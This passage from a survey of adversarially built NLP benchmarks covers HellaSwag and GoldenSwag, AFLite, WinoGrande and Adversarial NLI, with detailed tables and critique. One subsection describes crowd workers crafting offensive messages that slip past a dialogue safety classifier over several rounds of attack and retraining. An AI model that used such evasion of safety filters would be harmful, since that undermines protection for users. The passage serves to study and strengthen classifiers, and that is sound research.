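| Another ending equally good | 21.1% | 31.3% | 16.3% |
| Wrong answer in the key | 3.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| No sensible ending at all | 4.1% | 10.0% | 1.2% |

Several of these figures are less reliable than they look. Chizhov and colleagues blamed GPT for the ungrammatical ActivityNet contexts, but GPT wrote only the wrong endings. The contexts are captions written by people, and many stop mid-sentence because the format requires it, which Claude may have mistaken for an error. Claude also knew the official answer when it judged the answer key, so the 3.7% may be too low.

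Zellers and colleagues wanted wrong endings that people would find ridiculous. Chizhov and colleagues think an ending should be wrong only because of how it relates to the context. If it is nonsense by itself, a model can reject it without using the context. The two teams disagree mainly about whether spotting nonsense counts as common sense, and less about what the dataset contains.

In a later revision of the paper, Chizhov and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the annotator and compared its labels with those of two people on 100 questions. The model's labels for the grammar of the context matched the two people's 76% and 80% of the time, about as often as the people agreed with each other (78%). The two people agreed only 40% of the time on whether a question had an implausible wrong ending. Their lists of equally good alternatives barely overlapped, and the researchers dropped that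 category from further analysis, so the 21.1% in the table deserves little weight.

### Answering without the question

The second half of the audit repeats, with newer models, the test that had exposed SWAG. Chizhov and colleagues ran ten open models, eight with 1 to 2 billion parameters and two with 32 billion. For each ending they computed the average log-probability that the model gives to its tokens,

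$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(w_i \mid c_i),$$

where $w_1, \dots, w_n$ are the tokens counted and $c_i$ is all the text that comes before $w_i$. The ending with the highest average is the model's answer. They also had the two large models read all four endings together and reply with a number.

Then they removed the category and the context, leaving only the first words of the final sentence, if there were any (such as "The man"), and ran everything again. On average, 68% of the models' answers stayed the same. Replacing the context with "Lorem ipsum" filler text had a similar effect.

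Chizhov and colleagues published the share of questions a model got right both with and without the context, and the share it got right only without the context. In the table below, accuracy without the context is the sum of these two shares.

| Model and method | Whole question | Context removed | Same answer both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, log-probability | 45% | 37% | 71% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, log-probability | 62% | 47% | 69% |
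| SmolLM2 1.7B, log-probability | 69% | 52% | 71% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, log-probability | 84% | 62% | 71% |
| OLMo 2 32B, log-probability | 87% | 65% | 74% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, reply with a number | 92% | 70% | 70% |
| OLMo 2 32B, reply with a number | 86% | 50% | 50% |

Chizhov and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that the context plays no decisive part in about 68% of cases. When a question has an obvious answer, a model can choose it with or without the context, so an unchanged answer doesn't show that the model ignored the context. The loss of accuracy is more informative. Without the context, the large models lost between 22 and 36 points, whereas BERT lost 12 on SWAG. HellaSwag may therefore depend on its contexts more than SWAG did, but the comparison is loose because BERT was retrained on the endings alone and the large models were not.

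The accuracies without context are still a problem for the benchmark. Qwen's 70% is not far from BERT's 74.8% on SWAG, and Qwen reached it without any such retraining. All ten models answered the same 18% or so of the questions correctly without the context, which would almost never happen if they were guessing independently. On the questions Claude had marked as having no sensible ending, the two large models still chose the official answer between 70% and 83% of the time.

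Chizhov and colleagues thought memorisation could not be the main explanation, because many of the repeated answers were wrong, and memorising the key would not produce wrong answers. They also found a cue in the length of the endings. Llama 3.2 1B was right 72% of the time when the correct ending was the longest, and 59% when a wrong ending was the longest. Part of this cue comes from the scoring method. Average log-probability tends to rise with length because later words are easier to predict.

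### GoldenSwag and other repairs

Chizhov and colleagues used their results to select a cleaner subset, GoldenSwag. They removed questions with bad grammar, a nonsensical context or correct ending, a disputed answer key, or more than one good answer. They also removed questions whose endings differed greatly in length. Finally, they removed every question that at least seven of the ten models had answered correctly without the context. This left 1,525 questions (15.2% of the original validation set), 98.2% of which come from WikiHow.

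The large models scored higher on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag and the small ones scored lower, so the subset separates them more widely. Without the context, the small models scored below chance. This is weaker evidence of quality than it seems, because the final step had removed exactly the questions that those models answered correctly without the context. Since GoldenSwag was itself filtered against particular models, testing whether the cues are gone requires models outside the original ten. *FIN-bench-v2* (2025), a set of tests for Finnish language models, includes 1,000 GoldenSwag questions in a corrected machine translation.

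*HellaSwag-Pro*, by Li, Li and colleagues, builds on HellaSwag's idea with 11,200 new questions in two languages. It varies the questions in seven ways to test whether a model that knows a commonsense fact can still use it when the wording or form changes.

*PerCoR* describes a filtering method that starts from real pairs of contexts and endings, so it doesn't need a language model to write wrong endings. The researchers used it to make an easier and a harder version of HellaSwag's validation questions, and tested GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 27B on both. If people wrote every option, a model can't pass the test by telling machine writing from human writing. But an ending borrowed from elsewhere may happen to fit, so people still have to check the questions.

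Even a flawless set of questions might not measure only common sense. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Among the 17 capability benchmarks, tests of different abilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often ranked the models as similarly as tests of the same ability did.

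## AFLite and WinoGrande (2019–2020): removing whole questions that models find easy

SWAG and HellaSwag kept their contexts and replaced the wrong answers, which only works when a program can write hundreds of wrong answers. Many datasets have no wrong answers to replace. An NLI pair takes one of three fixed labels, for example, and a photograph's label depends on what it shows. The builder of such a dataset can still use an adversary model, but has to delete whole items. Deletion also avoids adding machine-written text that a later model could learn to recognise.

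The Allen Institute had already tried a simple version. In *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018) collected 7,787 multiple-choice science questions from school exams and ran two crude programs on them. One searched 280 gigabytes of web text for the sentence that best matched the question plus each option. The other picked the option whose words occur unusually often near the question's words. The 2,590 questions that both programs got wrong became the Challenge set of the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC). A question about what a barometer measures was too easy because many web pages give the answer. The Challenge set does include a question about which property of a mineral you can determine by looking at it. The answer is luster, but "mineral" often occurs near "hardness", a wrong option, which partly explains why the programs failed. Six other systems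 scored between 24% and 27% on the Challenge set, where guessing gives 25%. Five of them got at least half of the remaining questions right. But nearly all six began with a similar text search, so they shared a weakness with the filter. In *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset*, Boratko, Padigela and colleagues (2018) found that simple searches returned irrelevant sentences even though useful text was often available, so some of the difficulty came from poor searching. Researchers still use the Challenge set as a reasoning test, as in *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026).

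Each ARC program answered each question once, so a lucky guess could keep a question out of the Challenge set. If both programs guess at random among four options, at least one is right 44% of the time. AFLite (lightweight adversarial filtering), first developed for a set of pronoun puzzles, reduces this problem by collecting many predictions for each item.

### Crowd-written pronoun puzzles

The Winograd Schema Challenge consists of 273 puzzles written by experts. Most come in pairs called twins. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" refers to the trophy. Replacing "large" with "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. A program that always prefers the same noun gets only one of the twins right, so the pairs were supposed to defeat simple word association.

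By 2019, language models were scoring around 90% on a variant of the Winograd Schema Challenge. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) asked in *WinoGrande* whether the models had acquired common sense or were exploiting accidental patterns. An earlier check had found that 13.5% of the original puzzles could be solved by word association.

Mechanical Turk workers wrote WinoGrande's questions in pairs of similar sentences, called twins, for $0.40 a pair. To keep the subjects varied, each writer had to include a word from a randomly chosen WikiHow article. The two sentences had to share at least 70% of their words. Three other workers then checked each question. A question passed if most of them chose the intended answer, they agreed that it was unambiguous, and the words next to the pronoun didn't give the answer away. Of 77,000 questions, 53,000 passed.

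### How AFLite scores a question

Sakaguchi and colleagues ran AFLite on these questions as follows:

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions (5,000 for training and 1,000 for validation), then discard those questions.
2. Run the partly trained model once on the other 47,000 and store the vector it produces for each. These vectors never change.
3. Pick 10,000 questions at random and train a linear classifier on their vectors. This classifier (a logistic regression) adds up the numbers in a vector with different weights and chooses an answer from the total. Record its predictions for all the other questions. Do this 64 times with new random splits.
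4. Give each question a predictability score.
5. Delete the 500 questions with the highest scores, or fewer if fewer than 500 score at least 0.75.
6. Go back to step 3. Stop when fewer than 500 questions reach 0.75 or no more than 10,000 are left.

The predictability score of question $i$ is

$$\mathrm{score}(i) = \frac{\text{correct predictions for } i \text{ while held out}}{\text{all predictions for } i \text{ while held out}}.$$

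In one puzzle, William can only climb beginner walls while Jason climbs advanced ones, and the reader has to say which of them is weak. Each of the first 64 splits holds out 37,000 of the 47,000 questions, so this puzzle receives about 50 predictions. Suppose, for illustration, that 44 of the 50 are correct. The score is then $44/50 = 0.88$, above the threshold.

Whether a question survives depends on how many others resemble it. Suppose that 3,000 questions are above the threshold and the top 500 all score 0.96 or more. The program deletes those 500 and keeps the William puzzle for now. If many of the deleted puzzles followed the same pattern, the next classifiers have fewer examples to learn it from. They might get William right only 36 times out of 50, and the program would keep the puzzle because 0.72 is below the threshold. If the pattern is still common, the score stays high and a later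 pass deletes the puzzle.

The filter left 12,282 questions. At 500 deletions per pass, this took about 70 passes and 4,500 linear classifiers. That was practical because each classifier trains quickly on stored vectors, whereas HellaSwag's filter had to fine-tune BERT-Large again in every iteration. But AFLite's scores become less precise as the dataset shrinks. By the end, with 10,000 of the 12,282 questions used for training, each question gets only about 12 predictions.

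### What the filter did to WinoGrande

The deleted questions often had a pattern of positive and negative words. In one, a monkey loved to play with balls but ignored blocks because he found "them" exciting. A program can answer by matching "loved" with "exciting". There is no such match in a question that survived, in which Robert woke up at 9:00 and Samuel at 6:00, so "he" had less time to get ready for school. Filtering by counts of single words would have missed these patterns. When Sakaguchi and colleagues tried it, the vectors for the two answers remained almost as easy to tell apart as before.

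AFLite also split up many twin sentences, because it can delete one and keep the other. A program with a fixed preference for one noun can then get the remaining sentence right without getting its twin wrong. Sakaguchi and colleagues say about a third of the surviving questions have no twin, while *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) puts the share at slightly more than half and adds that many of these questions aren't true Winograd schemas.

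The 12,282 questions left after filtering include all the test and validation questions, plus 9,248 for training. Sakaguchi and colleagues also released 31,690 deleted questions as extra training data, bringing the whole dataset to 43,972 questions. RoBERTa, trained on all the available training data, scored 79.1% on the 1,767 test questions, and BERT scored 64.9%. The majority answer of three crowd workers was right 94.0% of the time. When RoBERTa was trained and tested on only the words around the blank, it scored 50.0%, the same as guessing. WinoGrande did much better on this check than SWAG had.

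The choice of training questions made a surprising difference:

| RoBERTa's training questions | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 9,248 that survived the filter | about 50% |
| 640 from the full training set | 58.6% |
| 2,558 from the full training set | 67.6% |
| 10,234 from the full training set | 74.7% |
| All 40,938 | 79.1% |

More than three-quarters of the full training set consists of questions that AFLite deleted, and including them raised RoBERTa's accuracy from chance to 79.1%. RoBERTa may have learned something besides accidental patterns from these questions, or the test may still contain the patterns that the filter was meant to remove. A less interesting explanation is that RoBERTa's training failed to get started on only 9,248 difficult questions. Sakaguchi and colleagues mention the result only in a footnote and ran no experiment to test these explanations.

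### WinoGrande scores since 2019

UNICORN, the model trained on several commonsense datasets together, reached 91.2% on WinoGrande. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* argues that it reached this score despite little progress in commonsense reasoning. General-purpose models have scored somewhat lower. *WinoWhat* (2025) lists 80.2% for the largest Llama 2, 83.7% for Gemma 2 27B and 87.5% for GPT-4, which had a few solved examples in its prompt. The test answers aren't public, so researchers usually report results on the 1,267 validation questions.

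AnotherWrapper (2026), a site that collects published scores, still ranks Claude 3 Opus first on WinoGrande among the models it tracks, at 88.5%. Anthropic released that model in March 2024. Developers of the strongest newer models probably seldom publish WinoGrande scores, so we can learn little about those models from the ranking.

Scores may not be able to rise much above 91% anyway. Ojastu, Kuulmets and colleagues (2025), in *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset*, translated the test questions by hand, found that 89 of them (5%) were ambiguous or had the wrong answer in the key, and repaired these in the translation. Two people then answered the Estonian version and agreed with the key 95% and 92% of the time. The first marked 22 questions as undecidable and the second marked 106, but both marked only eight of the same questions.

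### A theory of the best possible filter

Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, worked out what AFLite is trying to achieve and tested it on existing datasets. Their theory starts with a representation $\Phi$, which turns each item into a vector, and a family $\mathcal{M}$ of classifiers, such as all logistic regressions. For any set of items $S$, they define the representation bias $R$ as the average accuracy these classifiers reach when they train on part of $S$ and predict the labels of the rest from the vectors. The ideal filter would search the full dataset $D$ for the subset with the lowest $R$ that still contains at least $n$ items:

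$$\min_{S \subset D,\; |S| \geq n} R(\Phi, S, \mathcal{M}).$$

Nobody can carry out this search on a real dataset, because even 50 items have about $10^{15}$ subsets. But Le Bras and colleagues showed that, when every held-out part has the same size, $R$ is just an average over the items,

$$R(\Phi, S, \mathcal{M}) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} p(i),$$

where $p(i)$ is the expected accuracy on item $i$ when it is not in the training part. AFLite's predictability score estimates $p(i)$. Deleting the items with the highest scores brings down the average, which is why the algorithm makes sense as an approximation. It isn't exact, because each deletion also changes what the classifiers learn from and so the scores of everything left. AFLite recomputes the scores after each batch but doesn't look ahead.

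This theory uses "bias" broadly, since $R$ is high whenever labels are predictable, for good reasons or bad. $R$ is low for a set of mislabelled items, just as a shuffled answer key would have satisfied SWAG's definition of an adversarial dataset.

Le Bras and colleagues first tried AFLite on made-up data, where they knew which patterns were spurious. They arranged points in concentric circles and labelled each point by its circle, so that no straight line could separate the two classes. Then they gave 75% of the points extra features that let a linear classifier guess the label. Across four versions of this data, filtering cut the accuracy of logistic regression from 74–84% to 51–53%. A non-linear classifier, which could use the circles, fell from 84–97% to 71–91%. AFLite had found the planted cue, but the researchers had chosen a linear cue and a non-linear genuine pattern, and spurious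 and genuine patterns in real data may not differ in this way.

### Filtering SNLI and ImageNet

Le Bras and colleagues ran AFLite on SNLI using vectors from three models. For each filtered version of the dataset, they trained new models on the training split and tested them on similarly filtered questions.

| Source of the filter's vectors | Training pairs left | BERT | RoBERTa | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
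| No filter | 550,000 | 91.3% | 92.6% | 88.1% |
| ESIM with GloVe | 138,000 | 74.7% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| BERT | 109,000 | 61.8% | 71.4% | 80.3% |
| RoBERTa | 92,000 | 57.0% | 62.6% | 77.8% |

RoBERTa's accuracy fell by 30 points on data filtered using RoBERTa itself. The loss of most of the training data explains only a little of this drop, since RoBERTa still scored 88.3% after training on 92,000 pairs chosen at random. Repeated filtering also contributed to the drop. When Le Bras and colleagues instead deleted the most predictable pairs in one pass with a single model, RoBERTa scored 72.1% on the remaining pairs.

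The result also depends heavily on which model supplies the vectors. RoBERTa scored 16 points higher with the weakest filter than with a filter that used its own vectors. Weaker filters had also led to higher scores in HellaSwag's experiments.

Human accuracy dropped by ten points, and further with each stronger filter. It remained well above the models' accuracy, and Le Bras and colleagues emphasised that it was still high.

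RoBERTa had scored over 90% on both MultiNLI and QNLI, a dataset in which the task is to decide whether a sentence answers a given question. After filtering, it scored 66.2% on MultiNLI and 77.7% on QNLI.

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs and a standard test for image recognition. Le Bras and colleagues used vectors from EfficientNet-B7, then one of the strongest image classifiers, and kept the hardest 40% of the photographs. EfficientNet-B7's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 63.5%. With a random 40% of the training photographs, it was 78.8%, so most of the drop came from the choice of photographs. They did not measure how well people did on the filtered set.

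### Easy items and biased items

The case for AFLite depends on the inference that an item contains artifacts if a shallow linear model can classify it correctly. *Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?* (2023) states this inference explicitly when it applies AFLite to questions about the order of events.

In both WinoGrande and the SNLI experiment, the linear classifier's inputs were vectors from a RoBERTa model that had already trained on a sample of the same task. That training arranges the vectors so that a linear output layer can pick out the answer. The classifier can therefore use anything RoBERTa learned from the sample, including genuine inferences as well as shallow patterns.

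An item can also be easy because it requires a common skill. To solve the William puzzle, a person uses the fact that weak climbers stay on easier walls. If thousands of other puzzles are also about which person is worse at something, a classifier can learn to answer them all. The score is 0.88 whether the classifier has learned how weakness relates to difficulty or has only learned to match one negative word with another.

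Examples from SNLI suggest that AFLite removes both kinds. In one deleted pair, a woman is preparing to run on a treadmill and the hypothesis is that she "is preparing to sleep", a familiar trick of SNLI's writers. In another, the premise describes a man in a green apron smiling behind a food stand, and the hypothesis is "A man smiles". That inference is easy, but leaving out details is a basic form of entailment. AFLite kept a pair in which an older gentleman speaks at a podium and the hypothesis is that a man is giving a speech. The pair is labeled neutral, though plenty of people would say the hypothesis follows. It may have been hard to classify because the label is doubtful.

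The fall in human accuracy also suggests that AFLite removed some genuinely easy examples, a possibility Le Bras and colleagues acknowledged. People don't answer NLI questions by looking for words like "nobody", so removing only artifacts should have barely changed their scores. In ImageNet, AFLite kept photographs of a butterfly's cocoon and chickadees in odd poses, and deleted many that resembled one another. The deleted photographs are easier to recognise, but a classifier that recognises a typical monarch butterfly by its wings is using a real feature of the butterfly.

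AFLite is better described as a way to find what a given model can already learn from a dataset, but someone has to look at the deleted items to decide whether the model learned the right thing.

### Training on what is left

A filter that deletes useful examples could still improve a model if it also deletes enough misleading ones. Le Bras and colleagues tested this by training RoBERTa on all of SNLI, on the 182,000 pairs the filter kept, and on 182,000 pairs chosen at random, then evaluating the three models on several out-of-distribution tests.

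One of these, HANS, contains pairs that fool a model which relies on shared words. For example, "The judge thanked the lawyer" doesn't entail "The lawyer thanked the judge". The hypothesis may reuse words from the premise in any order (lexical overlap), copy a run of consecutive words (subsequence), or copy a complete phrase or clause (constituent). NLI Diagnostics consists of hand-written examples of different kinds of inference, and the stress tests add distractions and typing errors, among other things. These are some of the results, averaged over five training runs:

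| Test | All 550,000 pairs | 182,000 at random | 182,000 filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, lexical overlap | 88.4% | 56.6% | 94.1% |
| HANS, subsequence | 28.2% | 19.6% | 46.3% |
| HANS, constituent | 21.7% | 13.8% | 38.5% |
| Diagnostics, world knowledge | 51.8% | 56.4% | 53.9% |
| Diagnostics, who did what to whom | 72.6% | 71.2% | 69.9% |
| Stress test, competence | 77.9% | 68.4% | 79.1% |
| Stress test, distraction | 73.5% | 73.0% | 72.0% |

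Training on the third of the data that remained after filtering gave large gains on HANS. It made little difference on the other tests, where results ranged from 2.7 points worse to 2.1 points better than training on all the data.

There are also reasons to be cautious about the HANS gains. Le Bras and colleagues used only the pairs whose right answer is "not entailed", so a model could score higher just by answering "entailed" less often, without understanding more. The filter had changed the balance of labels, leaving many more neutral pairs than contradictions. The constituent score also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 15 points.

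They also fine-tuned two of the models further on the training data from each round of *Adversarial NLI*, in which people had written the hypotheses to fool a live model. Starting from filtered SNLI raised accuracy from 58.5% to 65.1% in the first round, from 48.3% to 49.1% in the second and from 50.1% to 52.8% in the third. In this experiment, they did not include a random subset for comparison or repeat the training with different random seeds.

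The WinoGrande results don't show whether filtered training data is better. A RoBERTa model trained on WinoGrande scored 90.1% on the original Winograd puzzles, compared with 83.1% for one trained on 1,886 puzzles written by students. But WinoGrande's training set is far larger and includes the questions that AFLite removed. Sakaguchi and colleagues also warned that such gains might partly reflect accidental patterns in the older benchmarks.

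For images, the out-of-distribution test was ImageNet-A, whose filter is much harsher than AFLite's because it keeps only the hardest items, whereas AFLite deletes the easiest and keeps those of medium difficulty. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) downloaded photographs of 200 kinds of object and ran two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on ten crops of each. They dropped a photograph if either version recognised the object in any crop or gave the right answer more than 15% confidence. They also limited how often the same confusion could appear, and graduate students picked out the clear pictures by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 remained after the classifier step and 80 were included in the final set of 7,500 photographs. People recognised about 90% of the objects. Ordinary classifiers usually score at least 90% on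 standard photographs of the same objects, but on this set a newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.2% and DeiT-base, which has a quite different architecture, scored 28.2%. DenseNet-121, which played no part in the filtering, also scored about 2%, so many of the difficulties were common to other models. Even after fine-tuning on 80% of the hard photographs, ResNet-50 scored below 2% on the rest.

Le Bras and colleagues found that EfficientNet-B7 scored 10.4% on ImageNet-A after training on their filtered 40% of ImageNet, 8.5% after training on a random 40%, and 20.6% after training on the full dataset. The filtered images were better training data than a random sample of the same size, but using them instead of the full dataset roughly halved the score.

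## Adversarial NLI and Beat the AI (2019–2020): people writing questions against a live model

AFLite only deletes items from an existing dataset, but people who can see a model's answers can look for its weaknesses and write new items that target them. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), Dinan, Humeau and colleagues had crowd workers do this to a classifier that flags offensive messages.

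### Three rounds against a safety classifier

The original classifier was a BERT model trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Workers tried to write messages they considered offensive but the classifier marked as safe. Each worker could earn up to five points, with two tries for each point, and saw the classifier's label after every try. Once the team had 1,000 successful messages, it retrained the classifier on them and opened the next round. From then on, a message succeeded only if both the original classifier and the latest version marked it as safe. For comparison, the team collected 3,000 offensive messages from workers who were not trying to fool a classifier.

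The workers' average score fell from 4.56 points in round 1 to 2.56 in round 2 and 1.6 in round 3. About 18% of the comparison messages contained an obscenity, compared with 2.6% of the round 1 messages and 1.2% of the round 3 messages. The word "not" appeared in 2.8% of the comparison messages and 9.8% of the round 3 messages.

The table gives F1 scores, which here combine the share of offensive messages that a classifier flags with the share of flagged messages that are offensive.

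| Test messages | Original classifier | Retrained on 3,000 ordinary messages | Retrained on three adversarial rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 82.1 | 78.0 |
| Ordinary messages | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.7 |
| Round 1 | 0 | 68.6 | 78.2 |
| Round 2 | 0 | 31.8 | 62.1 |
| Round 3 | 0 | 13.7 | 59.9 |

Training on the attacks instead of ordinary messages made the classifier much better at catching similar attacks but about four points worse on the other two tests. Adding the round 2 attacks also seems to have made it miss some messages that the earlier version caught. The version trained only on round 1 scored 32.1 on the round 3 messages, all of which had got past the newer version trained on rounds 1 and 2.

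Dinan and colleagues then let workers attack the final classifier with replies in a conversation, whereas the three earlier rounds had contained only single messages. The average score rose again, to 2.89. One worker answered a person who loved reading by saying that the menu doesn't count, a remark that isn't offensive by itself.

### One round of Adversarial NLI

*Adversarial NLI* used the same cycle of attack and retraining to build a much larger dataset, ANLI. A team from the University of North Carolina and Facebook ran three rounds on Mechanical Turk. In this example from round 3, the context is a news story about a goose that ran onto the pitch during a rugby match while the crowd chanted its name.

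1. A writer receives the context and a target label, here entailment. The instructions describe the three labels as "definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" and neither.
2. The writer composes a hypothesis to fit the label: "The crowd believed they knew the name of the goose running on the field."
3. The adversary model labels the pair, and the writer sees the probability it gives to each label. If the model is right, the writer tries again, up to five times in round 1 and ten times in later rounds. In this case, the model wrongly answered "neutral".
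4. The writer explains why the model might have failed. This writer suspected that the word "believed" had made the statement look uncertain.
5. Two other workers label the pair. If both agree with the writer, the item counts as a verified failure. If only one does, a third worker decides. If the checkers agree with each other on a different label, their label replaces the writer's. The team discards the item if there is still no agreement.
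6. At the end of the round, the team divides the items into training, development and test sets, trains a new adversary and starts again.

The development and test sets contain only verified failures. Items that the checkers relabelled go only into the training set, as do items that the model got right, whose labels nobody checked.

These unchecked items make up most of the training data. Well under a tenth of ANLI's 162,865 training items can be verified failures, so training on ANLI mostly means training on hypotheses that people wrote to fool a model but that didn't fool it. When the team compared training sets of equal size, the verified failures were much more useful, and in the later rounds a model trained on the unchecked items did no better than chance.

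### What changed from round to round

Some of the contexts in round 3 came from sources other than Wikipedia, so the table also shows its Wikipedia items separately.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, Wikipedia only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary model | BERT-Large | RoBERTa ensemble | RoBERTa ensemble | RoBERTa ensemble |
| Its training data | SNLI, MultiNLI | SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER, round 1 | SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER, rounds 1 and 2 | SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER, rounds 1 and 2 |
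| Source of contexts | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech, how-to articles and others | Wikipedia |
| Training items | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 | 19,920 |
| Test items | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 200 |
| Model error rate before checking | 29.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% | 14.8% |
| Verified model error rate | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
| Average number of tries | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 7.4 |
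| Average time per verified failure | 199 s | 355 s | 284 s | 337 s |

FEVER is a dataset of factual claims paired with evidence from Wikipedia. The ensembles consisted of several RoBERTa models trained with different random seeds. The system picked one at random for each turn, so writers could not exploit the quirks of a single model.

One in every five or six hypotheses produced a verified model failure in round 1, compared with one in twelve in round 2. Checkers upheld about 62% of the model's apparent errors in round 1 but only about 49% in rounds 2 and 3. As a model makes fewer real mistakes, mislabelled items make up a larger share of its apparent errors, so checking becomes more important.

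The error rate more than halved between rounds 1 and 2, but the drop can't be attributed specifically to the round 1 training data, because the team also replaced BERT with RoBERTa and added FEVER to the training data. RoBERTa trained without any ANLI data scored 54.0% on the round 1 test set, so it correctly labeled about half of the examples that had fooled BERT. Adding the round 1 data raised its score to 68.7%.

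The higher limit on tries could also have lowered the error rate and raised the average number of tries, even with an unchanged model. A writer who never fooled the model on a given context added at most five failed hypotheses in round 1 but up to ten in round 2.

The Wikipedia items allow a cleaner comparison between rounds 2 and 3 because the architecture, the kind of text and the limit on tries stayed the same. The main difference was that the round 3 model had also trained on the round 2 data. On these items, the verified model error rate fell from 8.1% to 6.9%. It was about 9% on round 3's other texts, so the overall round 3 rate rose slightly.

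The team did not measure the writers' skill. If writers improved with practice, the error rates understate how much the model had improved. *Adversarial NLI* treats the rising time per verified failure as evidence that each round was harder, but the average time rose only between rounds 1 and 2. On the Wikipedia texts, writers needed more tries in round 3 than in round 2 but slightly less time, which might be a sign of practice. Separating the writers' improvement from the model's would require some writers to keep attacking an old model while others attacked the new one. A later NLI study made this comparison over 20 rounds.

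### Results on ANLI and on older tests

The table shows how accuracy changed as the team added data to the training set. Random guessing gives 33%. The MultiNLI scores are for genres that also appear in MultiNLI's training data.

| Model and training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI and MultiNLI | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% | 91.3% | 86.7% |
| BERT, plus round 1 | 44.2% | 32.6% | 29.3% | 91.3% | 86.3% |
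| BERT, plus rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3% | 45.2% | 33.4% | 90.9% | 86.3% |
| BERT, plus rounds 1 to 3 | 57.2% | 49.0% | 46.1% | 90.9% | 85.6% |
| RoBERTa, SNLI and MultiNLI | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% | 92.6% | 90.8% |
| RoBERTa, plus FEVER | 54.0% | 24.2% | 22.4% | 92.7% | 90.6% |
| RoBERTa, plus FEVER and round 1 | 68.7% | 19.3% | 22.0% | 92.8% | 90.9% |
| RoBERTa, plus FEVER and rounds 1 and 2 | 71.2% | 44.3% | 20.4% | 92.9% | 91.0% |
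| RoBERTa, plus FEVER and rounds 1 to 3 | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% | 92.6% | 91.0% |
| XLNet, all of the above | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% | 91.8% | 89.6% |

BERT's score of zero on round 1 follows from how the team built the test set. The test sets for rounds 2 and 3 contain failures from a whole ensemble, so RoBERTa, the adversary in those rounds, could have scored higher than 19.3% and 20.4%. Both scores were still below chance, as they were in a later re-test, and the team concluded that writers had found weaknesses common to models of this class.

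However, the weaknesses are more common in some models than in others. RoBERTa scores higher than two other pretrained models, BERT and XLNet, on SNLI and MultiNLI. But when all three are trained only on those two datasets, RoBERTa scores lowest on both rounds 2 and 3.

The models mostly improved on rounds that were in their training data. BERT was not an adversary in round 3, so its scores there are a fairer test of transfer from earlier rounds. Training on the more than 60,000 items from rounds 1 and 2 raised its round 3 accuracy from 28.8% to 33.4%, which is no better than guessing. Adding the round 3 data raised it to 46.1%. Some of the difficulty in round 3 came from unfamiliar kinds of text, but these results are little evidence that training on two rounds prepares a model for the next.

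Training on ANLI data barely changed accuracy on the older tests. The team reported a record 92.9% on SNLI with ANLI data, up from the previous best of 91.6%, but RoBERTa already scored 92.6% without it. When the team replaced part of the ordinary training data with the same amount of ANLI data, accuracy on SNLI and MultiNLI changed by at most half a point.

After training on ANLI, RoBERTa improved clearly on some out-of-distribution tests, from 62.1% to 80.6% on a stress test of numerical reasoning and from 81.6% to 85.9% on a test of antonyms. Its scores changed by less than a point on tests of negation and of pairs with many shared words, although *Adversarial NLI* describes the data as useful for both. Its score on the Hard items that Gururangan and colleagues had picked out of SNLI rose from 84.5% to 84.7%. The model trained with ANLI also had more training data overall, which may account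 for part of the gains.

### Clues in the hypotheses and in the writers' habits

The team checked ANLI for the kind of artifacts that had undermined SNLI. RoBERTa trained on only the hypotheses from all the datasets scored 71.4% on SNLI. On ANLI it scored 49.7% in round 1, 46.3% in round 2 and 42.8% in round 3. Hypotheses alone predict the labels less well in ANLI than in SNLI, but the round 1 score is still well above chance.

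In rounds 2 and 3, reading the context raised scores by only 2.6 and 1.6 points. The team concluded that the test sets were so hard that the best models could do no better than guess from the hypothesis. It also checked whether poor training data might be the cause, and found that RoBERTa trained only on ANLI scored about 86% on MultiNLI, so the data can teach the task.

Keeping only the examples that fool a model could also create some of these clues. If the model usually treats "not" as a sign of contradiction, the hypotheses with "not" that fool it will mostly have another label. Gururangan and colleagues had warned that deleting easy items could cause the same reversal. The ANLI team did not test this explanation.

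Models can also learn the habits of individual writers. To guard against this, the team reserved some writers for the test sets and reported results on their items separately. *Adversarial NLI* calls the difference negligible, but its results show a pattern:

| RoBERTa's training data | All ANLI test items | Items by writers absent from training |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MultiNLI | 31.1% | 31.4% |
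| Plus FEVER and round 1 | 35.8% | 36.8% |
| Plus FEVER and rounds 1 and 2 | 43.7% | 41.4% |
| Plus FEVER and rounds 1 to 3 | 53.7% | 49.7% |

For a model that had never trained on ANLI, items by the writers held out of training were no harder than the other writers' items. A four-point gap appeared only as the model trained on more of the other writers' items, and the same happened with BERT. So part of the improvement on ANLI probably comes from familiarity with particular writers.

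### The kinds of inference in each round

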